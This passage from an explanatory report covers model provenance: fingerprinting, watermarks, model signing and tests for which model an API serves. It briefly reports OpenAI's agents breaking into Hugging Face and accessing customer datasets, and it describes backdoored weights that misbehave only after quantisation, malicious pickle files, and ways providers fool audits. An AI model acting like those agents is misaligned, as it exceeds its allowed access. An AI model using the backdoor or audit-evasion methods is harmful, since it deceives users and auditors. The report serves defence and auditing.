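Other tests compare how two models process the same prompts. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses 250 fixed knowledge questions, lists the words that each model's late layers favour, and measures the overlap between the lists. A model's overlap with the original was 0.92 after quantising to 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 after quantising to 4 bits. The highest overlap between any two different models was 0.81, so the margin at 4 bits is small.

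The overlap was higher for models trained separately on identical data (0.48) than for fine-tuned versions of one base model (0.39). After correcting for differences in vocabulary, the scores were nearly equal (0.35 and 0.33). A high score can therefore mean shared data instead of shared weights. Wu and colleagues also tested five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The method ranked the correct base model first or second every time, but the base model is the Qwen or Llama model whose weights DeepSeek reused, not the teacher, R1.

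*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. This pattern stayed similar after quantisation, fine-tuning and merging, but attacks that break a model's safety training can disrupt it.

### Marks that pass through distillation

A provider can detect distillation by marking its model's answers. In one common kind of text watermark, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the provider makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, G. If half the vocabulary is green, the count in T tokens of ordinary text should be close to T/2, and the tester calculates how many standard deviations it is from that:

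z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a weak preference for the watermark's green tokens. Suppose 52% of its tokens are green, compared with 50% expected by chance. A sample of 200 tokens would have 104 green ones and a z-score of about 0.6, which is too low to distinguish from chance. A sample of 10,000 would have 5,200 green ones and a z-score of 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The tester should count each repeated phrase only once, because repetitions are not independent evidence.

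Tom Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in 2024. With access to the suspect model's weights, they detected it with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the model's training text was watermarked.

The provider has to watermark its answers before the distiller collects them, and the distiller can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers. A positive result also doesn't prove that anyone deliberately distilled the model, because customers publish a lot of AI-written text that another developer could easily collect from the web.

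A developer can also train a watermark into a model's weights so that it appears mainly on certain subjects, such as health. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* proposes this scheme and reports that the watermark survived completely in all three models in the fine-tuning test that erased most of the fixed replies. It also reports that the watermark survived quantisation and pruning. The scheme's creators ran these tests themselves.

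### Suppressing the marks

Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes for marking models, acting as a dishonest host who has the marked model's weights and sells access to it through an API. The host knows how the scheme works but not the secret queries, and the model's owner can only send queries and read answers. The attacks made all the secret queries fail for eight schemes, 94% for a ninth, and 65% for the tenth.

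Most of the schemes rely on fixed replies. The simplest attack prevents the model from starting its answer with the words it considers most likely. The owner can respond by accepting the agreed keyword anywhere in the answer, which reduced that attack's success against Instructional Fingerprinting to 38%. The host can then generate several answers, look for a word that recurs, and suppress it. This spoils factual answers, because the correct word also recurs, so the host intervenes only when the model is unusually confident. With these refinements, the attacks suppressed every Instructional Fingerprinting reply and lowered the model's scores on standard tests by less than 5%.

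This weakness is hard to fix. A model is unusually confident about a planted reply because it has memorised it. An owner could train the model less on the reply, but ordinary fine-tuning would then be more likely to erase it.

Some schemes search for inputs that only the owner's model answers in a particular way, without planting anything in the model. These inputs are gibberish, which a small language model can detect. Used as a filter, such a model separated one scheme's 128 secret queries from real users' questions almost perfectly.

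Nasery and colleagues say they bypassed all ten schemes completely, but that overstates the result for the tenth, which uses a subject-specific watermark. If 65% of the queries fail, 7 out of 20 still succeed. That would be ample evidence of the model's origin if queries succeeded on unrelated models only 1% of the time.

All these attacks work only if the host controls the owner's access to the model. If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner can run the model without the host's filters or compare the weights directly.

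### Forged claims of ownership

An accuser can also fake the evidence. Anyone with a model's weights can search for queries that produce odd replies, then claim to have planted them. A thief can plant new secret queries in a stolen copy and present them as proof of ownership.

An owner can guard against false ownership claims by registering the watermark before releasing the model. The owner calculates a hash of the secret queries, the model's replies and a random string, then deposits the hash with a third party that records the date. The hash is a commitment, which fixes the mark without revealing it. In a dispute, the owner reveals the queries, replies and string, and anyone can check them against the hash. A forger who finds queries after the release can't produce a commitment dated before it. If a thief adds a new mark to a stolen copy, that mark will have a later date than the owner's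 and will be missing from the owner's original model.

Registration proves that the owner had chosen certain queries and replies by a certain date, but it doesn't help against removal. If the host suppresses the replies, the owner has no matches to present.

Registering queries in advance doesn't stop every forgery. In 2023, Jian Liu and colleagues pointed out that an accuser could register adversarial examples made on their own model. These can transfer to other models, so an innocent developer's future model might give the expected replies. The accuser should therefore not choose the replies. In a scheme called Chain & Hash, a hash of the queries determines the replies. A neutral tester should also try the registered queries on unrelated models.

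### Three disputed models

In 2024, users noticed that a model called Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which came from another developer. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included questions about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. The developers of Llama3-V withdrew it under public pressure. The same year, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b, which was later found to be a leaked model from the French developer Mistral. Zhu and colleagues compared its weights with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which confirmed that Mistral had built it on Llama 2 70B.

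The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE has no such clear result. Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Alibaba's licence allows such reuse, so the accusation was that Huawei had lied about where the model came from.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple fingerprint. For each layer, it measures the spread of the numbers in each of four attention matrices, which gives four curves across the layers. It then correlates the corresponding curves of two models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found very similar curves in models with a known common origin, including one that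 Alibaba itself had upcycled.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. The accusers were anonymous. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the analysis's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

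The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights.

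The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it appears. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two unrelated curves with the same general shape can correlate strongly. Some pairs of models within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Later tests of the method produced conflicting results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gave high scores even to unrelated models, while HuRef's scores for them stayed near zero. The results probably depend heavily on which unrelated models are tested. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test for models behind an API, deliberately includes unrelated models with similar designs and training methods.

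The weights of Pangu and Qwen are both public, so anyone can run a stronger test. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu, but they describe Pangu's origin as unclear and draw no conclusion about it. Huawei could provide better evidence by publishing copies of Pangu saved early in training. If Huawei trained it from scratch, the first copies would have nearly random weights and show no relationship to Qwen.

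## Signed model files and attacks on model repositories

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs to know that the file is the one its publisher released. Most people download models from hubs, which are websites where users upload them. Hugging Face runs the largest hub. If the invoice company decides to run its own model, it will probably request one from Hugging Face by name. An attacker can exploit this by getting the company to load either a file that runs malicious code or a working model with altered weights.

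### Files that run code when opened

A file of weights only needs to contain numbers, but many developers save their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when a user loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it. Developers use them legitimately for tasks such as reading weights into a table, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands before the model processes any input.

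*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have contained code for stealing credentials and for taking remote control of the victim's computer. MalHug, a scanning project, found 91 models that were being used to exploit users, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions for calling functions. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 21% offered only pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

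Scanners check pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. An attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't on the list or by calling a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners. PyTorch, the main software library for training models, has a loader that allows only a short list of approved functions. This loader rejected models in 219 of 1,426 popular repositories, and the maintainers of some other libraries switch it off so that their models will load.

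PickleBall uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. In its creators' tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Converting a model to safetensors is simpler where it's possible, but the program that loads the file can still have faults. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found serious flaws in model libraries from NVIDIA and Salesforce, and both companies have fixed them.

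### Lookalike and abandoned names

A safe format doesn't protect against altered weights. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model otherwise behaved much as before. The researchers uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

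An attacker can sometimes get a model's exact name, leaving no misspelling for a careful user to spot. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. An attacker can then register it and upload a model under the old name, and every program that requests the model by that name will download the attacker's version.

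If the author deleted the account, these programs stop working until the attacker uploads a model, which may alert their owners. The owners may get no such warning if the author first moved the models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. When the attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

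Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services listed models whose authors no longer had accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it. Both times, they gained access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was an isolated container with limited access, while on Azure it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment.

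Saraf and Balassiano also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, and references to reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models with missing authors and blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. In September 2025, they wrote that the underlying risk remained.

A user can avoid the attack by requesting a specific commit, a saved version of the repository identified by a hash of its contents. An attacker can't reuse that hash for different files. The user still has to pick a genuine version.

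An attacker could also break into the hub. After OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account from the company that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other public models or datasets. Most users lacked the independent check on downloaded models that a publisher's signature would have given them.

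### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The signing program first calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. Hashing the files separately lets a computer process several at once, which saves time on large models. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model in a single pass would take about 17 minutes.

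The program then writes a manifest that lists each file with its hash, and signs it with the publisher's private key. It stores the result in a separate file, so the same method works for any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged.

A publisher can show that a key is its own with a certificate that links a long-lived key to the organisation, but someone could steal that key. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher proves its identity through an existing login system, and Sigstore then issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model.

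Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The publisher can also watch the log for signatures it didn't authorise, such as those made by a rogue employee.

To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature and the identity in the certificate, recalculates the hash of each file on disk, and compares the hashes with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends verifying the files immediately after download and ideally again just before loading the model, because someone could change them in between.

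Users have to know whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, publishes the email address and login service that its signatures should name. Signing alone would not have stopped PoisonGPT, because its creators could have produced a valid signature as "EleuterAI".

The manifest must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and other small files distributed with the weights, files that many publishers leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents the attack.

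### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's release. IBM signs its Granite models and calls the feature experimental.

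OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each uploaded model with the identity of the user's account. The signature proves which account uploaded the model, so an attacker who took over an account could sign models with its identity. If a hub identified accounts only by name, someone who re-registered an abandoned name could sign as its former owner.

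Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on the main hubs. The closest figure is for a different kind of signature, which Hugging Face users can add to each change they make to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. These signatures were hard for outsiders to check because, as *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes, Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available.

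Signatures help only if someone verifies them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that when a company's servers download a model, verification is still a manual step. If an operator forgets it, the servers will load a tampered model just as they would a genuine one.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or login signed these exact files, but not that the model is accurate, fair or safe. A publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and a signed pickle file can still run malicious code. A signature also doesn't help API customers, who need other evidence of what a remote server is running.

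A signature no longer matches a model once anyone changes the weights. A company that fine-tunes a signed model can sign its own version and record which model it started from, but it has to vouch for the changes itself.

Quantisation makes this a problem even for people who don't train models. Many people run large models on their own computers as GGUF files, a format that usually stores weights at reduced precision. The publisher signs the full-precision weights, but a third party often makes the GGUF version. The third party can sign it too, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this second signature proves only who made the file. A dishonest third party could insert a backdoor while quantising, and its signature would still be valid.

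A user could check the file by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 met their criteria. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process. All omitted the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. The build environment can affect rounding, and small differences in rounding can change the stored weights.

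The missing information was often recoverable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When they added the right arithmetic setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A single compiler setting also produced identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. Most of this gap therefore looks fixable with better records and a standard setting.

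### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Repeating the quantisation doesn't help if the original weights were malicious. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues described such an attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). The attack works because quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model.

The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and calculates its quantised version, then works out how far each full-precision weight can move without rounding to a different value. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for example, a weight that rounds to 0.3 can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. This applies projected gradient descent, the method used to make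 adversarial images, to the model's weights. The published model passes safety tests, but when a user quantises it, its weights round to the same values as the harmful model's. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the quantised model wrote insecure code.

GGUF files are harder to attack this way because the software searches for a rounding scale for each block of weights, so changing one weight can change how others round. Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF in *Mind the Gap* (2025).

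This attack would pass every check described so far, because the publisher's signature is valid and the third party quantised the model honestly. Liu and Tsai therefore say that their method cannot detect it. The invoice company would have to test the quantised version it plans to run, and would find the problem only if its tests happened to trigger the bad behaviour.

### Records of data and training

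Some developers want to extend the chain of evidence back to the training data. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software. Two common formats for it are CycloneDX and SPDX. Sharif objects that both describe a model's history without any cryptographic way to verify it, and has proposed a signed chain of records running from training data to a model's answers. His proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed standard.

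A training attestation is a signed claim that a model came from a particular process and particular inputs. The claim can include a hash of the dataset, as C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests. The hash would reveal later changes to the data, but not poisoned data that was present when the hash was computed.

A signature doesn't make a claim true either. Huawei could sign a statement that it trained Pangu from scratch, but this would add little to its public denial. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this limit and lets users decide whose claims to believe. They can stop trusting a publisher that made a false one. Records can also leave out steps that matter. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires a quantiser to record the calibration data, the sample text that determines which weights to preserve most accurately.

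The records would still be useful after someone discovers a bad model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 had served as the base for other models, but they had 419 fine-tuned descendants. By another count, 657 of the flagged models were in use across 1,239 applications on Hugging Face. The owners of those descendants and applications could learn that they were affected by searching a reliable bill of materials for the flagged model's hash.

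## Testing which model an API is serving

Signatures don't help API customers, who never receive the model file. Customers get only text and technical details that the provider controls. A provider can therefore save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy of the advertised one without telling them.

A customer can compare an API's answers with those of the genuine model. Even the genuine model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so researchers look for an output fingerprint, a statistical pattern across many answers, rather than for identical answers. Provenance fingerprints are used instead to show that one model was derived from another.

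### Evidence of substitution

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version in common use. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could affect the answers.

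The test can't identify why answers differ. The company might have quantised the model, watermarked its answers or made a mistake in its sampling settings. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers to one prompt were unusually alike, which a lower sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model favour its most likely tokens) could explain. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The results date from summer 2024, so they don't show how these companies serve models now.

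More recent tests cover shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models without disclosing how they obtain it. Many of their customers live in countries where the developers don't sell access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three services and tested the 24 endpoints between September and December 2025. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, meaning their answers most resembled those of a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the right model, but not closely.

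Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence that the service used that model, but not proof, and that it doesn't show what the operator intended. They also don't extend the figure to the 14 services they didn't test.

Another reason for caution is that the test may have confused closely related models in some of the 11 failures. Only four failures pointed to a different developer's model. In one of these, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini resembled Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B. The other seven pointed to a relative of the advertised model. In two of those seven, the relative was the bigger version (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), and a cheating reseller would have no obvious reason to make that swap.

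Two services' GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4 9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, but their accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model as small as GLM-4 9B would almost certainly have done far worse, so something else probably solved those problems.

All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the fingerprint check but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. The researchers suggest that the services ran the real model but switched off its reasoning or cut it short to save money, in which case customers didn't get the service they had paid for.

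### Asking the model its name

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable test, because its training data may contain many conversations in which an assistant gives another model's name. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, so an API that really served this model would usually fail the test.

A dishonest endpoint can easily pass a test that asks the model to identify itself. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use, every substitute claimed to be the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used a system prompt to tell three models that they were Meta's LLaMA. This usually worked, though one model sometimes replied that Mistral AI had trained it. Even without a misleading prompt, the models they tested gave only a family name and a developer.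 When asked for their size or numerical precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

### Recognising a model's style

Models differ in the words they use most, their sentence lengths and their formatting. An auditor can collect answers from several known models, label each with its source, and train a classifier on them. The auditor then runs the classifier on answers from the API. The test can use ordinary questions, so the provider cannot detect it. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy in distinguishing models from different developers and about 80% in distinguishing larger from smaller models in the same series.

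A test needs fewer answers if its questions are chosen because models answer them differently. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and colleagues published in 2025, sends a short list of such questions, including direct questions about identity. It converts the answers to a list of numbers and finds the closest match among stored results for known models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions.

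The 11 shadow endpoints failed a fingerprint check called LLMmap. To measure its error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But the honest endpoints in this trial served only three models, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini weren't among them.

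LLMmap returns the nearest match from its list of models, so it can give a misleading name if the real model isn't on the list. This may have happened with the supposed GLM-4 9B.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and her co-authors' method, Model Equality Testing (MET), doesn't try to name the model. It tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures the gap between the two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

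MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(API, API) − 2 · average k(reference, API)

Here k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The researchers prefer a version that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 6 positions on average, two answers from the API also agree at 6, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the API at only 4. The MMD is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If the API served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

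To decide whether an MMD of 4 is large enough to matter, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the MMD. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues reported a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the API returned plain text instead of separate tokens, the test had less power against these models, but it still detected every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, which it detected about three quarters of the time. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. An audit cost less than $1.

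The test did worse on the six controlled endpoints, where it missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest results. It can also reject an honest provider whose software generates text slightly differently from the auditor's. Cai and colleagues point out that such differences can put even reputable providers' answers far from the reference.

### Ranks and one-word answers

Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues proposed the rank-based uniformity test (RUT) in 2025. For each prompt, the auditor generates several answers with the genuine model, scores them along with the API's single answer, and finds where the API's answer ranks. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts. If it serves a different model, the ranks tend to bunch together, for example near the bottom. Zhu's team used the test to look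 for quantised substitutes. The auditor needs the genuine model's weights, so the test works for Llama but not for Claude or GPT.

Bruckner uses much shorter answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often. The full test has ten such questions in each of four languages, on topics including numbers, letters, colours and animals.

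For each question, the auditor compares the distribution of the API's answers, q, with that of a trusted copy, p, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p · log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q/a), where a = (p + q)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the genuine model's distribution of answers to a question and the API's is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answers in common. If the genuine model always returns 42, and the API returns 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The auditor averages the divergence over all the questions and rejects the claim that the API is serving the genuine model if the average is above a threshold.

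Bruckner ran the test on 165 models for $34.44 in total. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, it was 10.6%. With error rates this high, the test is better for choosing endpoints to examine more closely than for accusing anyone.

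Those error rates come from comparing two halves of the same set of answers, which is easier than a real audit. When the trusted copy came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Some providers gave very different answers while supposedly serving the same model. The divergence between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.716, higher than the median of 0.463 for two unrelated models. Different precision or a recent update could explain such cases, and Bruckner presents them as deviations, not as evidence of fraud.

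The study left out models that always reason before answering, because their answers don't come directly from a single prediction. According to Tian, customers can't switch off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the published error rates don't apply to these models.

### Quantised models

Quantisation is the hardest substitution to detect, because a quantised model has almost the same weights as the original and gives almost the same answers. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

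Other approaches did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. That gap is within the ordinary variation between runs, and a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a lower score on the setting. The researchers also had the model always pick its most likely token, to remove randomness. Across 100 prompts, the outputs of commercial APIs still never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines, because processors and software round numbers differently.

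Studies of MET report very different levels of statistical power. The original study reported a median of 77.4% across several models and kinds of change. In Cai's experiments on smaller models, with similar prompts and answer lengths, power against quantisation was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, the same as for a test that cannot detect the difference. A customer would therefore need to try the test on the model in question before relying on the higher figure.

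Token probabilities provide a much stronger signal. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token's probability with the one the API returns. But this requires the model's weights, and many APIs return few probabilities or none. Even genuine copies give slightly different probabilities on different hardware.

A loss of a third of a percentage point on MMLU would hardly matter to many customers. Quantisation matters much more if a model's weights are designed to misbehave only after it. A company that relies on a safety test of the full-precision version cannot reliably tell from the answers alone that its provider is running a quantised version.

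### Providers that try to pass the test

So far, we have assumed that the provider doesn't try to avoid detection. A provider that expects an audit could try to recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. This would cost very little, since audits make up a tiny share of traffic.

Tian trained a simple classifier on 407 audit questions, including LLMmap's questions and requests for random numbers. It detected 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. Hiding a question inside an ordinary request reduced the detection rate to 46%. A classifier trained without requests for random answers detected 4% of them, but one example was enough for it to recognise the type. Bruckner's argument that everyday questions are hard to filter, because an auditor can reword them endlessly, therefore holds only until the provider learns what to look for.

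KBF, a method that Yijia Fang and colleagues published in 2026, tests a model with questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge, such as boiling points and the heights of mountains. These questions are harder to detect, and the classifier recognised none of them at first and 40% after one example. Tian's simplified version flagged 97% of substitutes and 3% of sessions that used the advertised model. But KBF needs a separate set of facts for each model, and for one of the three models Tian tried, only six facts were stable enough to use.

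A provider can also mix models, answering a random share of requests with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested this with a large Llama model and its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-positive rate. However, the provider would still run the genuine model for 80% of requests, so it would give up most of the savings.

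### Training a weak model to pass

A provider could go further and fine-tune the cheap model to imitate the advertised one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, call this fingerprint spoofing and name their attack GhostPrint. The attacker knows how the audit works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

The attacker first fine-tunes the weak model on the strong model's answers to similar questions. The weak model then writes several answers to each question, and the attacker uses his own version of the auditor's test to pick the most convincing one. He fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers too. To keep costs down, he uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The table shows how often three weak models passed as larger models from the same family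 before and after this training.

| Weak model and its target | LLMmap | Style classifier | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7.2% → 58.5% | 6.7% → 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7.4% → 71.3% | 33.3% → 40.0% |
| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% → 80% | 28.8% → 64.0% | 43.3% → 60.0% |

The attack worked very well against LLMmap, which the genuine strong models passed only 81% to 92% of the time, but much less well against MET. The MET percentages appear to come from 30 trials each, in which case Qwen2's improvement amounts to two extra passes. The untrained Phi-3 mini passed 43.3% of the time, so the test was already weak in that setting.

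Imitating another developer's model was harder in some respects. A Gemma model trained to imitate Qwen2 and a Qwen2 model trained to imitate Gemma both passed the style classifier more than 95% of the time, but passed LLMmap in 0% and 6% of trials, respectively.

The training changed the weak models' style but left their abilities about the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the disguised Gemma 2B scored 8.72% and the real 7B model scored 49.58%. A customer who measured accuracy on its own work would notice a gap that large. The gap was much smaller for Phi-3, where the disguised mini scored 78.01% and the real medium scored 85.52%.

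The paper also proves that perfect imitation is impossible under certain conditions. Let W be a weight matrix in the strong model and W′ the corresponding matrix in the weak one. Suppose W has rank k₁ (the number of its independent rows) and W′ has a lower rank, k₂. The matrix that LoRA adds to W′ has rank at most r, so the adjusted matrix has rank at most k₂ + r. If that is less than k₁, the adjusted matrix cannot equal W, and the two give different outputs for some input. For input vectors of length 1, the largest difference is at least the smallest non-zero singular value of W − W′.

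This doesn't prove that an auditor can always catch an imitator. The proof concerns a single matrix, while the auditor sees only the output of the whole network, and networks with different matrices can produce the same answers. The proof also doesn't apply to a provider that retrains all the weights. A second theorem in the paper shows that if the audit questions are similar enough to vary in only a few directions inside the model, an attacker can use a small addition to match the strong model's matrix closely on all of them. LLMmap's short list of questions fits that description, which may be why it was so easy to fool.

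### Switching models in mid-conversation

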